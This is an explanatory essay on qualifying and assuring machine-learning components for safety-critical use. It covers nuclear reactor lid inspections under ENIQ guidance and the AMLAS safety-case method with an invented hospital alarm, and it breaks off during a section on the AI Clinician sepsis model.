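In a pressurised water reactor, metal tubes pass through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel at 60 to 80 openings called penetrations. Hot water and mechanical stress can slowly crack the nickel alloy used there. Such a crack was first reported at the French reactor Bugey 3 in 1991, and several leaks followed at other plants, according to *Nondestructive Evaluation* (2006) from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI). A crack that grows through the wall lets reactor coolant escape, and one that runs far enough around a tube can break it off and leave a hole in the vessel.

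Inspectors look for these cracks while the reactor is shut down. They move a probe over the inside of each penetration, send high-frequency sound into the metal and record the echoes. EPRI Journal's *From Hours to Minutes* (2025) compares the data from one lid to a strip four miles long, on which the signs of a problem might take up a quarter of an inch. Analysts review the data in shifts around the clock, and they get tired. At one American plant, analysts overlooked or misjudged cracks in several successive inspections, according to an EPRI brief from October 2022.

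### How qualification works

Swedish regulations, which *PBM2* quotes, require plants to inspect reactor vessels and certain other components with systems "qualified to reliably detect, characterise and size defects". The usual European method of qualification comes from the utility-led European Network for Inspection and Qualification (ENIQ). ENIQ published the fifth issue of its *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing* in 2026.

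The plant operator first specifies the component, the defects that inspectors must find and the performance required. If nobody can say what kind of defect to expect, ENIQ considers qualification impossible. The operator or the inspection company then writes the inspection procedure and a technical justification, which gathers all the evidence that the procedure will work. The evidence can include physical reasoning, mathematical models, laboratory results and experience from other plants.

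Practical trials on test pieces provide further evidence. The inspectors know where the flaws are in an open trial but not in a blind one. A qualification body judges the justification and the trials together and issues a certificate. This body may be an independent company, a separate unit within the utility or a panel formed for that one qualification. The regulator decides separately whether to approve the inspection.

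ENIQ's *Qualification Levels and Approaches* (2025) recommends setting the amount of evidence by the component's importance for safety and by how much the plant relies on inspection to keep the component sound. A weld around the reactor vessel would need a very detailed programme, while a short statement based on existing evidence may be enough for a minor component.

Trials alone would rarely be convincing, because realistic test pieces are expensive and can contain only a small fraction of the flaws that might occur. The technical justification has to explain why success on those few flaws would extend to the rest. For example, if the system finds a small crack at an awkward angle, which reflects little sound towards the probe, it should also find larger cracks at better angles, because they reflect more. Test pieces therefore contain mainly "worst-case" defects.

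### Guidance for learned components

ENIQ's *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (RP13, 2021) adapts this method to models that analyse inspection data. In 2026, ENIQ added RP13 to the methodology's list of recommended practices, which organisations may use as they see fit.

The list of changes in the 2026 issue doesn't mention machine learning anywhere else, and one of the general rules fits a learned component badly. ENIQ considers a procedure unsuitable for qualification if it does not describe the decision steps in full detail, because the result could then depend too much on the expert who applies it. Nobody can write out a neural network's decision steps, but a frozen model gives the same answer to the same data whoever runs it, so the reason for the rule hardly applies. RP13 treats such a model like any other software package with a version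 number.

RP13 distinguishes four uses of a model and concludes that all of them require qualification.

| Use | What the analyst examines | Why ENIQ wants the model qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Second check | All the data, independently of the model | The model's results may still sway the analyst |
| Alert | All the data, with suspicious areas marked | The marks influence the analyst |
| Partial substitute | Only the areas that the model marked | Nobody else checks the unmarked areas |
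| Full autonomy | Nothing | The model does the whole analysis |

EPRI (2025) disagrees about the second check, writing in a guide for utilities that a plant can use its model for oversight, as a backup, without any qualification. The argument is that the qualified analysis takes place anyway, so the model can only add to it. This holds if the analysts finish before anyone sees the model's output and if they search just as carefully when they know that software will check their work. A plant can enforce the first condition by keeping the two analyses apart, as EPRI did in a field trial. The second is much harder to ensure, because an analyst at the end of a night shift may count on the backup.

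Using the model as a partial substitute saves the most time while keeping a person involved. Lloyd's Register's guidance on AI for inspections leaves responsibility for the outcome with qualified personnel and their organisations. That may be the right legal position, but ENIQ is more realistic in saying that the model takes over responsibility for the areas it leaves unmarked. ENIQ wants qualification for this use to focus on whether the model detects flaws and locates them correctly.

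### What changes when the criteria come from data

In a conventional procedure, engineers derive the criteria for recognising a flaw largely from physics, and analysts add their experience. A machine learning component learns its criteria from training examples. ENIQ therefore expects the technical justification to contain more experimental evidence and less physical reasoning. Physical reasoning is still useful, for instance to show that simulated flaws produce realistic echoes.

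Developers need separate datasets for training the model and for testing it as they work on it. The qualification body controls a third, reserved for qualification. Sun, Ramuhalli and Meyer (2023), in *An Assessment of Machine Learning Applied to Ultrasonic Nondestructive Evaluation*, worked with 1,556 images of flaws, but these showed only 26 flaws in six specimens. If a developer splits such images at random, the model can score well by recognising the specimen, so Sun and colleagues tested each model on specimens left out of its training data. They also found, in a preliminary analysis, that wrong labels on images from the edges of flaws could reduce accuracy by 20% or more.

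**Augmented data.** Real cracks are too scarce to train most models, so developers add simulated or altered ones. EPRI trained its model for penetrations on data from retired vessels, new vessels and test pieces, but all the flaws ran along the tube. It used virtual flaws to train the model on cracks running around the tube, which could eventually sever it. ENIQ permits augmented data if the developer declares and justifies their use. The qualification data should then include real cracks of the simulated kind, because a trial on the same simulations would not reveal errors in them.

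A model can struggle to detect a flaw that a person would easily see if its training data included few like it. ENIQ therefore suggests that under-represented types of flaw may count as worst-case defects. By this standard, cracks running around the tube were an obvious choice for testing EPRI's model. EPRI later tested the model on more than five times the data that an American qualification requires, including such cracks, and it flagged every flawed region. However, it flagged between 13% and 59% of the data, and a model that flags more than half of the data will hit many flaws by chance. EPRI attributes the high rate to the unusually large number of flaws in the test pieces. This explanation is reasonable, but the same result with few flags would have been much stronger evidence.

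ENIQ allows only frozen models into qualification. RP13 outlines a way to keep learning from new inspection data by training a second model while inspectors use the frozen one. Inspectors may use the second model's results only after it has also been qualified.

Freezing a model makes problems found on site slower to fix, as EPRI's field trial in early 2022 illustrates. The model kept flagging a harmless condition at the ends of the tubes. The team retrained it on site with three files from the previous inspection and used benchmark data to check that detection had not become worse. Retraining reduced the share of data flagged from 5% to 2%. In a qualified inspection, the team would have had to submit the new version to the qualification body before using it.

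ENIQ's general methodology prefers open trials for the procedure and uses blind trials mainly to examine people. For a learned component, RP13 recommends combining the two into a single blind trial, since the operator matters less and the test must stay independent of the model's development. Otherwise, a developer who knew the flaws could tune the model to them. The qualification body may require the model to find every flaw at or above the target size. It can add smaller flaws, which the model is allowed to miss, to see how much margin the model has. Analysts who will use the model still take a separate blind examination.

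### What 29 detections out of 29 support

Probability of detection (POD) is the chance that an inspection finds a flaw of a given kind and size. It is the same thing as sensitivity, except that inspectors usually plot it as a curve against the size of the flaw. From a trial in which each flaw was either found or missed, a statistician can fit such a curve, for example

ln[POD / (1 − POD)] = b₀ + b₁ ln(a),

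where a is the size of the flaw and the trial data determine b₀ and b₁. Aircraft, space and oil companies often require "90/95", as Virkkunen (2025), in *Tekoäly helpottaa laatutason tarkastuksia*, notes in slides for Finnish industry. It means a POD of at least 90%, shown with 95% confidence.

Without a curve, a tester can show this by finding 29 out of 29 separate flaws of the relevant kind in independent trials. The number 29 comes from applying the earlier bound for failure-free tests to a failure probability of 10%. It is the smallest number that suffices, because 0.9²⁹ is 0.047, which is below the required 0.05, while 0.9²⁸ is 0.052. If the tester decides beforehand to allow one miss, the trial needs 46 flaws.

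The trial is hard to pass by luck, but good systems often fail it too:

| True POD | Chance of finding all 29 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 4.7% |
| 95% | 23% |
| 99% | 75% |

Passing the test is weaker evidence if the developer has made several attempts. If a developer submitted ten versions, each with a POD of exactly 90%, and each was tested on a fresh set of 29 flaws, the chance that at least one passed would be 38%. A qualification body therefore needs to count failed attempts too.

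Nuclear inspection trials often use too few flaws to support a claim like this. For example, finding all of 10 flaws shows with 95% confidence only that the POD is at least 74%. The remaining evidence has to come from the technical justification.

The calculation also assumes that the tested flaws are a random sample of those the claim covers. Suppose the model misses every crack of one type, which makes up 1 in 20 cracks across all plants, and finds all the others. Its overall POD is 95%, so the 90/95 claim is true. A random sample of 29 cracks has a 23% chance of containing none of the missed type. But at a plant where all the cracks are of that type, the model's POD would be zero.

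Qualification bodies choose difficult flaws on purpose, so their samples are not random. For a conventional technique, they can use physics to identify which flaws are difficult, which makes the result conservative. For a learned component, the result is conservative only if the chosen flaws are also difficult for the model, so there is a strong reason to look for gaps in the training data before choosing the flaws.

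### A regulator-funded test of a commercial model

American rules also require inspection systems' performance to be demonstrated, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has paid two national laboratories to test learned components independently. In *Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Automated Data Analysis*, Elen, Prowant and colleagues (2025) examined a commercial product from the Finnish company Trueflaw for analysing welds between dissimilar metals. These welds join, for example, a steel vessel nozzle to a stainless steel pipe, and their structure makes the echoes hard to interpret.

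The researchers scanned test pieces that contained mostly thermal fatigue cracks, using the same procedure used to collect the training data. A senior inspector then compared each mark from the software with the known flaws. The model found 92.5% of the flaws and missed three, which implies there were 40. The 95% bounds on this rate ran from 81% to 99%, so the result doesn't support a 90/95 claim. The version tested, from April 2025, would also have failed a trial that required finding every flaw.

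False alarms were common. Elen and colleagues report a false call probability of 44% and a precision (positive predictive value) of 0.44, which means that 56% of the marks they scored were false. The 44% and 56% presumably have different denominators. At that precision, an analyst would have had to dismiss about 47 false marks to find the 37 real flaws, which is still far less work than examining every scan.

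Elen and colleagues report in *Evaluation of Automated Data Analysis Systems for In-Service Inspections* that a later version found every flaw but produced more false alarms. Finding 40 out of 40 flaws would support a POD of about 93%, provided that the vendor didn't use anything it learned from the first test in the new version. Accepting more false alarms to miss fewer flaws is sensible for a screening tool, because its misses are harder to correct than its false alarms. Elen and colleagues give no results for human analysts on the same welds, so their figures don't show whether the model is better than people. Earlier tests for the NRC measured human inspection teams on 22 test blocks.

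### The first qualified use, at Ringhals

The first machine-learning component to qualify for a nuclear inspection analyses the penetrations in the reactor's lid, so the results for welds provide little evidence about it. Trueflaw and EPRI developed it, and the Swedish Qualification Centre granted the qualification in May 2025. ASNT's *AI Takes on Key Role in Qualified Ultrasonic Testing* reports that the Ringhals plant in Sweden used it during an outage on 3 June. Trueflaw's chief executive, Iikka Virkkunen, and a member of the Swedish Qualification Centre both contributed to RP13. This overlap is not surprising, because few people have experience with such models, but it makes independent tests more valuable.

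Vattenfall, which owns the Ringhals plant, chose the ambitious use, having the model screen all the data before analysts see any. EPRI shipped test pieces from the United States because Ringhals had none. Sweden kept its usual two stages, an open qualification followed by a blind one. In the blind stage, the model had to flag every flaw before any analyst could begin. It did, and all the analysts who then took the test with its help passed.

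During the first outage at Ringhals, the analysts didn't trust the model and reviewed all the data themselves. EPRI Journal reports that within several days they were confident it wasn't missing anything, and that they relied on it from the start of the second outage. The full review was a sensible precaution, but it could reveal a miss only if a crack was present, the model overlooked it and the analysts found it. EPRI Journal does not report any cracks at Ringhals. If there were none, the review showed that the model produced a manageable number of flags, but it provided no evidence about the model's POD.

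EPRI's 2022 trial is more informative. At an American plant with 78 penetrations, the model flagged about 2% of the data (141 metres out of 7 kilometres). Analysts who reviewed only those parts got the same results as the inspection company, which had reviewed all of it. The model flagged all the relevant locations, but EPRI doesn't say how many there were. The trial compared two analyses of the same echoes, so a crack that both missed would have counted as agreement.

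### Whether performance carries on unaltered

ENIQ argues in RP13 that learned components have an advantage over human analysts, who may perform differently on site than in an examination. A model's performance can be observed during qualification and is "expected to carry on unaltered in the actual inspection setting".

The model will produce the same flags from the same file in Stockholm and at Ringhals, on the first day and after ten years, but its performance also depends on which files it receives. ENIQ acknowledges elsewhere in RP13 that it expects performance to deteriorate on data poorly represented in the training set. Even small differences can matter. Sun and colleagues had to bring all their scans to the same amplification first because differences in that setting affected accuracy.

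ENIQ proposes using false alarms as an early sign of such deterioration. A typical inspection covers mostly sound metal and very few flaws, so a model has far more opportunities to raise a false alarm than to miss a flaw. If the model's performance declines, ENIQ expects the false alarm rate to rise first. One of EPRI's tests fits this idea. It used data from the plant where analysts had overlooked cracks, recorded mostly with a setup that was rare in the training data. The model flagged 13% of the data, compared with 2% in the field trial, and still flagged every flawed region.

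But Elen and colleagues produced a clear counterexample. They trained a model on a steel plate with four saw cuts and tested it on a section of pipe with three fatigue cracks, the largest of which extended 66% of the way through the wall. The model classified none of the 128 crack images as flawed. It also raised no false alarms on the 352 images of sound metal, so monitoring only for a rise in false alarms would not have revealed the problem. Its accuracy was 73% because most of the images showed sound metal.

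A model trained on the same plate and tested on a different pipe recognised 262 of 270 flaw images, again without a false alarm. The false alarm rate was therefore zero both when detection was excellent and when it had failed completely. These were research models with very narrow training, and no qualification body would accept one. Still, they show that unfamiliar data can make a model flag too little as well as too much. A plant should therefore also investigate an unusually low number of flags, although it may just mean that the component has few flaws. EPRI's model correctly flagged less than 1% of the data from a new vessel lid.

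Analysts may also perform differently on site than they did in qualification. Candidates know that test pieces contain many flaws. In the field trial, however, most flags came from welds or mechanical marks, and about 13% were false alarms with no identifiable cause. An analyst who has dismissed hundreds of harmless flags could easily dismiss a real crack. The 2026 methodology states that qualification alone cannot assure people's effectiveness on site, and recommends audits, repeat inspections and avoiding excessive time pressure.

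Gathering enough evidence from field experience will take a long time. If 1 penetration in 200 had a crack, a plant operator would expect to inspect 5,800 penetrations, or about 83 lids with 70 each, to encounter the 29 cracks needed for a 90/95 claim. Someone would also have to confirm each crack independently, which can mean cutting up the component. ENIQ requires an update of the qualification file when experience on site deviates from the qualification results, but a missed crack cannot prompt an update until another inspection or a leak reveals it.

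In the meantime, a plant could insert virtual flaws into its own new recordings and check that the frozen model flags them. This would reveal failures caused by a different probe, setting or weld, including failures that give no other sign. It would not reveal whether the model misses a type of real crack whose echoes differ from the simulated ones, so people would still need to examine some of the unflagged data.

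## A safety argument for the learned component (AMLAS)

In nuclear inspection, the technical justification explains why success on a few test flaws should extend to other flaws. Developers in other industries need a similar explanation for a learned component, and researchers at the University of York have published a method for building one, called Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) presents the first version, and *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) presents the current one. Despite its name, the method also covers components that only advise. Several of the 2021 examples concern cancer screening, where a clinician receives the output.

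AMLAS produces a safety case for the learned component alone. It provides an argument pattern for each of its six stages, which is a diagram of claims with blanks for the details. The developer fills in the blanks, attaches the evidence and states the assumptions. The stages run alongside development, and the team may have to return to an earlier stage if it finds a problem. The York researchers designed AMLAS mainly for models that learn from labelled examples and then stay fixed.

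| Stage | Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The component meets the safety requirements allocated to it in the defined setting | Descriptions of the system, the setting and the component's role |
| 2. Safety requirements | The requirements on the model correctly translate those on the component | Expert review or simulation |
| 3. Data management | The data are good enough to develop and verify the model | Justified data requirements, a log of how the team produced the data, validation results |
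| 4. Model learning | The team developed the model adequately | Development log, internal test results |
| 5. Model verification | The model meets its requirements on data that played no part in development | Independent test results, sometimes a mathematical proof |
| 6. Deployment | The component still meets its safety requirements inside the working system | Integration tests, log of assumptions, monitoring |

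### From a hazard to numbers

This example of a hospital alarm is invented, including its figures. Opioid painkillers sometimes make patients breathe too weakly after surgery. The hospital has 10,000 surgical stays a year, totalling 30,000 patient-days, and 100 of these patients have a dangerous episode. Nurses on their rounds currently reach 70 of them in time. The hospital wants an alarm that analyses readings from a bedside monitor and alerts a nurse, who decides what to do.

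In the first stage, scoping, safety engineers describe the ward, the system and the component's role in it, then work out which part of the risk the component has to control. Here the hazard is that a patient has an episode and nobody responds in time. The hospital decides to accept at most 15 such cases a year instead of the present 30. Hawkins and colleagues suggest comparison with an existing system as one source of such limits, along with standards and the views of experts and users. At this stage the component is required only to alert a nurse early enough, and often enough, to stay within the limit, and the requirement is not yet expressed in terms of machine learning.

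How often is enough depends on the nurses. Suppose they respond in time to 95% of correct alarms, and their rounds still catch 40% of the episodes that the alarm misses. If the alarm's sensitivity is s, the share of episodes without a timely response is

0.05s + 0.60(1 − s),

which is at most 0.15 when s is at least 0.82.

The 40% is easy to get wrong. The episodes that the alarm misses may also be hard for nurses to notice, like the faint cancers in the breast screening model. An engineer might instead assume that nurses will catch 70% of them, as they do of all episodes now, and so require a sensitivity of only 60%. If nurses really catch 40% of the missed episodes, an alarm with 60% sensitivity leaves 27 patients a year without timely help, and every later stage could be done perfectly without revealing the mistake. Hawkins and colleagues tell developers to consider human oversight and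 automation bias when they allocate requirements. They also warn that the setting can matter in less obvious ways. For instance, models that predict deaths among intensive care patients with Covid-19 are very sensitive to each hospital's admission criteria, which vary with demand for beds.

In Stage 2 (safety requirements), the team translates the requirement into terms it can test on a model. AMLAS calls for at least one requirement on performance and one on robustness, which is the ability to perform well when inputs differ somewhat from the training data.

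False alarms matter here because nurses will respond to 95% of correct alarms only if they believe them. Suppose they keep responding as long as at least one alarm in ten is real. With a sensitivity of 85%, slightly above the minimum, the alarm would be right 85 times a year and could be wrong up to 765 times, or about 2.5 times per 100 patient-days. A nurse also needs ten minutes to arrive and act. The requirements become:

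- **Performance:** the model detects at least 85% of episodes, at least ten minutes before they become dangerous, with no more than 2.5 false alarms per 100 patient-days.
- **Robustness:** it does so for patients with and without chronic lung disease, and with up to 30% of the readings missing.

A translation like this can lose part of the original meaning. Paterson and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has to recognise stop signs. The detector must find a sign in 95% of the video frames taken within 80 metres of it, report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. They then replace these requirements with a single one, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines misses, false detections and position errors, so a good result on two of them can hide a poor result on the third. Paterson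 and colleagues say that the developer must show that the original requirements still hold, but they don't do so in their example.

The 95% figure can be misleading if the tester pools the frames from all the signs. A detector that misses one frame in twenty at random will still detect every sign many times as the car approaches. A detector that never recognises one sign in twenty could get the same score, but the car would drive straight past that sign. The hospital avoids this problem by counting episodes instead of individual readings.

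### Data, training and verification

**Stage 3** covers data management. Training data partly replace a specification, so AMLAS treats them as needing their own requirements, and it uses four criteria.

| Criterion | Question | Requirement for the invented alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Do the data resemble what the component will receive? | All recordings come from adult surgical patients on the same type of monitor |
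| Completeness | Do they cover the conditions in the robustness requirement? | Episodes cover every combination of lung disease and missing readings |
| Accuracy | Are the measurements and labels correct enough? | Two clinicians mark when each episode began, and a third settles differences of more than two minutes |
| Balance | Are there enough examples of each class? | At least 500 episodes, although they occur in only 1% of stays |

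The hospital would need five years to record 500 episodes, so the developer has to use data from other hospitals and justify their relevance. The team keeps separate datasets for development, internal testing and verification, and people outside the development team manage the verification data.

Data can meet a requirement without serving its purpose. In the stop-sign example, the car will drive in the UK but the images come from Germany. Paterson and colleagues require every sign in the data to be one found on UK roads, and propose removing images with irrelevant signs. The remaining images would meet that requirement, but they would still show traffic driving on the right, with most signs on the opposite side of the road from where they would be in the UK.

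Completeness also quickly requires a lot of data. Paterson and colleagues list six features, such as rain, fog and damage to the sign, each with three or four levels, which give up to 1,728 combinations. Testing all of them with 29 signs each, the number that supports a 90% detection rate, would take about 50,000 images.

**Stage 4: model learning.** Developers train several candidate models, record why they made each choice and compare the candidates on the internal test data. Suppose two versions of the alarm meet the requirements. Version A detects 90% of episodes with 2.4 false alarms per 100 patient-days, and version B detects 87% with 1.2. By the formula above, A leaves 10.5 patients a year without timely help and B leaves 12.2. But if halving the false alarms led nurses to respond in time to 98% of correct alarms instead of 95%, B would leave 9.5. The team should therefore record its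 assumptions about how nurses respond in the development log, along with its technical reasons for choosing a version.

This stage can go wrong when a team compares many candidates on the same internal data. The best candidate's score is probably partly due to chance, so it will overstate how well that candidate performs on new patients.

**Stage 5: model verification.** People who did not develop the model test it on the data they kept back. These data should over-represent difficult but realistic cases, but need not be balanced or complete. Paterson and colleagues recommend collecting them with "an adversarial mindset".

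For the alarm, the testers use 200 episodes, 50 in each of the four combinations of lung disease and missing readings. If the model misses no more than 3 of the 50 in a group, they can claim with 95% confidence that its sensitivity in that group is above 85%, assuming that the episodes are independent and typical of the group. Even a model with a true sensitivity of 95% in every group would pass in all four only about a third of the time. The testers also run the model on ordinary patient-days to check the limit on false alarms.

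Mathematical proof can sometimes supplement testing. For a given image, a verification tool can prove that no change below a certain size will alter the model's answer. These methods don't yet scale to many of the large networks that industry uses, and the size of the change may be hard to interpret. In an illustration by Paterson and colleagues, the sign detector meets its requirement until simulated fog reaches a level of 0.5. The result is useful only if someone can show that real fog on the car's routes stays below that level.

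In **stage 6, deployment**, engineers check that the hardware, software and inputs match what the developers assumed, then repeat the verification tests on the installed system. A small device may have to store the model's parameters less precisely, which can make the model less accurate. In the hospital, the network might deliver one reading a minute when the training data had one every second, so the alarm would sound later.

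Monitoring continues after installation and has to cover both the model's performance and whether the requirements are still right. If the hospital cuts its night staff and nurses need 15 minutes to reach a patient, an alarm that gives 10 minutes' warning is no longer good enough, although the model has not changed. Paterson and colleagues describe a real case in which staff using a decision support system for diagnosing prostate cancer encountered hazards that the designers had not identified. In one, the software correctly reported cancer but marked too little of it on the map of the tissue. The team had to revise its hazard analysis.

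### What changes when the output is advice

NHS Digital, then the English health service's technology body, published *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* in 2023. The guidance treats the clinical pathway (the sequence of steps in a patient's care) as the component's operating environment. Clinicians should therefore help describe the setting, write the safety requirements, judge the data and test the installed system. For example, a nurse is more likely than an engineer to know that patients take off their finger sensors to eat.

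NHS Digital also recommends looking for hazards before starting AMLAS. One technique it lists applies guide words such as "late", "early" and "omission" to each flow of information. For the alarm, "omission" is a missed episode and "late" is an alarm that leaves the nurse no time to act. "Early" might mean an alarm that sounds before the patient looks unwell, so the nurse checks the patient, resets the alarm and leaves.

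Some requirements are hard to express as numbers. NHS Digital calls properties such as trust "soft constraints" and wants engineers, clinicians and safety specialists to agree at the start on how to judge them. It also mentions automation bias and situational awareness, but it sets no limit on the user's workload. In the invented hospital, workload determines the limit on false alarms, so omitting workload would remove half of the performance requirement.

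Measuring workload requires a test with people. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*, a British study protocol, describes a plan to turn hazards into requirements for the model and its user interface. The researchers will then measure in simulation how long it takes to recognise an emergency and act on it, and how heavy the workload feels. A similar simulation could check the assumption that nurses respond in time to 95% of correct alarms. The result would probably be optimistic, because people in a simulation know something is about to happen.

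Designers also choose when a clinician can intervene. In part of the study *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting*, pathologists at NHS hospitals completed and locked their own report before they saw the software's output. They then recorded any disagreement, which had to be resolved before the report became final. This order protects the pathologist's independent judgement and leaves a record of it, but it can't reduce the time spent on the first reading.

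The alarm can't work this way because it is meant to fetch a nurse who is somewhere else. If it misses an episode, the only remaining safeguard is the next round. Suppose the hospital comes to rely on the alarm and cuts back on rounds, so that nurses catch only 20% of the missed episodes instead of 40%. With a sensitivity of 85%, the number of patients without timely help rises from 13 to 16 a year, which is over the limit. The safety case therefore needs a requirement for the ward as well as for the model. The hospital must meet the ward requirement, and NHS Digital wants the manufacturer and the hospital to agree in advance who will monitor the system and who will manage changes to it.

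### When a passed test does not support the claim

A test result supports a safety claim only if several other things are true. Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, propose that developers argue for these separately. Their confidence arguments attach to particular points in the safety case, such as the assumptions about the setting, the choice of training data and the step from test results to the claim. For test evidence, they pose four questions:

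1. Could these tests reveal the faults that matter?
2. Does the quantity measured track the performance that matters?
3. Do the test cases represent real use?
4. Do the results extend to inputs that nobody tested, including ones that cause failures for unknown reasons?

*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) explains why the third question is so important. A simple test result weights every test case equally, so it can be far from the failure rate in use if the cases don't follow the demand profile, as in the breast screening model.

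Suppose the invented alarm passes verification with a sensitivity of 96%, missing 8 of the 200 episodes, 2 in each group. Nobody has noticed that all 8 misses were among the 12 patients who were receiving extra oxygen. Extra oxygen can keep a patient's blood oxygen reading close to normal while they are breathing too weakly, and the model has learned to rely on that reading. The developers listed lung disease and missing readings as conditions to test, but not oxygen treatment.

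In the test, 6% of episodes involved extra oxygen, and the model missed two-thirds of those, so the measured failure rate was 0.06 × 0.67 = 0.04. On this hospital's wards, half of all episodes involve extra oxygen, so the failure rate there would be 0.5 × 0.67 = 0.33. About 23 patients a year would get no timely help, which is fewer than the 30 without the alarm but more than the maximum of 15 claimed in the safety case.

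The easiest way for the team to find this gap would have been to ask a nurse at Stage 2 which treatments affect the readings. The testers could also have compared the treatments in the test data with those on the wards, or looked for something the missed patients had in common. Or they could have replaced the blood oxygen reading with a normal value in recordings of real episodes and checked whether the alarm still sounded.

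Burton and colleagues ran a check like this last one on a network that detects pedestrians. They looked for parts of the network that responded to the lower half of the body, then blanked out that half of each detected pedestrian in 383 test images. The ten parts they list were active about 80% to 85% of the time before the legs were hidden, and between 5% and 25% afterwards. The network may therefore be relying too much on legs, which a parked car or a pram can hide. A tester who looked only at the network's outputs would have missed this.

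The experiment raises this doubt but does little to settle it. The researchers had picked these parts for their response to legs, so a large drop was to be expected. They also don't report how many of the altered pedestrians the network then missed, which is the figure a safety case would need.

Once a team has found a gap, it can collect more data or make a narrower claim. With only 12 patients on extra oxygen, the alarm's true failure rate for them could be between about 35% and 90%, so the developers would need many more recordings from such patients. Until then, the hospital could use the alarm only for other patients, although it would then not help with half of the episodes. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* likewise recommends simpler conditions of use where the evidence leaves too much doubt. For example, if developers can't define every kind of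 pedestrian, they might require the system to detect all obstacles, human or not.

### Objections and replies

The argument takes its safety requirements from the system analysis, which AMLAS explicitly assumes has identified them correctly. If the hospital's engineers wrongly ask for 60% sensitivity, the safety case can show only that the alarm meets the wrong target. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* makes the related criticism that approaches centred on the AI function do not fully address how clinicians and AI interact in making a diagnosis.

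Paterson and colleagues largely accept this. They regard the link from hazards to model requirements as a strength of AMLAS, but say that developers must combine it with guidance on the whole system. They suggest their group's own guidance for autonomous systems in complex environments, or a sector's standards. This reply is fair, since no method for one component could cover everything around it. But it means that much of the hardest work for decision support lies outside AMLAS, including measuring the automation bias that the 2021 guidance tells developers to take into account.

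A complete file can also be mistaken for a sound argument. The 2025 version of AMLAS has 18 activities and 36 labelled items, including datasets, logs and reports. A reviewer could confirm that all 36 exist for the invented alarm without asking about oxygen. The York researchers warn that reusing an argument where it doesn't fit can be dangerous. They also note that a developer may need to justify confidence in the Stage 1 descriptions, but they leave those arguments out of the diagram for clarity. A developer who only fills in the diagram could easily skip them.

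Direct evidence that AMLAS reduces harm is scarce. *Review of the AMLAS Methodology for Application in Healthcare* (2022) consulted manufacturers and concluded that the method was clearly useful but needed a healthcare supplement. The University of York reports that AMLAS closely matches what manufacturers already do, which makes it easier to adopt but leaves unclear how much it adds.

Independent researchers have applied AMLAS to a pedestrian braking system. Two of the method's authors helped apply it to the AI Clinician in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, and two others helped apply it to a satellite system that detects wildfires. These cases show that teams can carry out the method and that it leads them to think about hazards, but none compares the result with what the same team would have done without it.

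Paterson and colleagues claim only "some evidence of applicability" and say that they are running further case studies. They leave open how to define precise metrics for safety requirements, how to justify the data criteria on safety grounds, and how to monitor whether the requirements and evidence stay valid. These questions are central to Stages 2, 3 and 6, so for now AMLAS gives developers better guidance on what they must justify than on how to justify it. One way to test AMLAS would be to give several teams the same component with known flaws, have half of them use AMLAS, and count how many flaws each team finds. This would be more practical than a trial that measured harm, which would take very long because serious failures are rare.

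Researchers are extending AMLAS to other kinds of AI. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it to models that learn by trial and error from rewards instead of labelled examples. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) places AMLAS and this extension alongside two newer approaches: PRAISE, which is about ethics, and the BIG Argument. The BIG Argument, from the York group, covers the safety case for a whole AI system, so it partly addresses the objection about scope.

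A safety argument is harder to make for a large language model. Paterson and colleagues say they are mainly concerned with traditional models, not generative AI, so a tool like Penda's AI Consult falls largely outside AMLAS. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the owner of such a tool often can't freeze the model, because another company maintains it and may change it without notice. There may also be no agreed right answer to test against. The paper offers templates for these situations, including one for comparing the system with existing practice and one for updating the safety case when the model changes. Its case study is a government system that evaluates tenders, so it doesn't show whether the templates would work for clinical advice. The owner of a clinical tool would also have to find out that the model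 had changed before updating the safety case.

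## Testing sepsis treatment advice against known hazards

Some decision support systems, such as the AI Clinician, advise on questions to which nobody knows the right answer. The AI Clinician, to which the York researchers helped apply AMLAS, recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels) for intensive care patients already diagnosed with sepsis. Too little treatment can deprive the organs of blood. Too much fluid builds up in the body, and too much vasopressor can cause bleeding or a stroke.

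*Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) presents the system as a demonstration that reinforcement learning can produce useful treatment advice from intensive care records. The system's developers, led by a team at Imperial College London, regard the first version as a proof of concept, which hospitals should not use as it stands.

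### How the AI Clinician learned to recommend doses

In reinforcement learning, a model uses rewards to learn which actions lead to good results in the long run. The researchers divided past intensive care stays into steps, each with a state (the patient's measurements at the time) and an action (one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses). In the original version, the only reward came at the end, and it was positive if the patient was alive 90 days after admission to intensive care and negative if not.

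For a version retrained in 2022, the researchers used a method called Q-learning. Q(s, a) is the total reward the model expects from giving dose a in state s and choosing the best dose at every later step. For each recorded step, training moves Q(s, a) towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward received at that step, s′ is the patient's next state, and the maximum is over all possible next doses a′. The number γ, which is at most 1, sets how much later rewards count. A death therefore lowers the value of the last dose first, and then the values of the doses that led up to it. The model recommends the dose with the highest Q.

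Choosing the dose with the highest estimated value can favour doses that doctors rarely used. If only three patients in some state received a dose and all three happened to live, that dose can look better than one given to 300 patients, of whom 270 lived. The model can't correct its estimate by trying the rare dose on more patients.

### Scoring advice without an answer key

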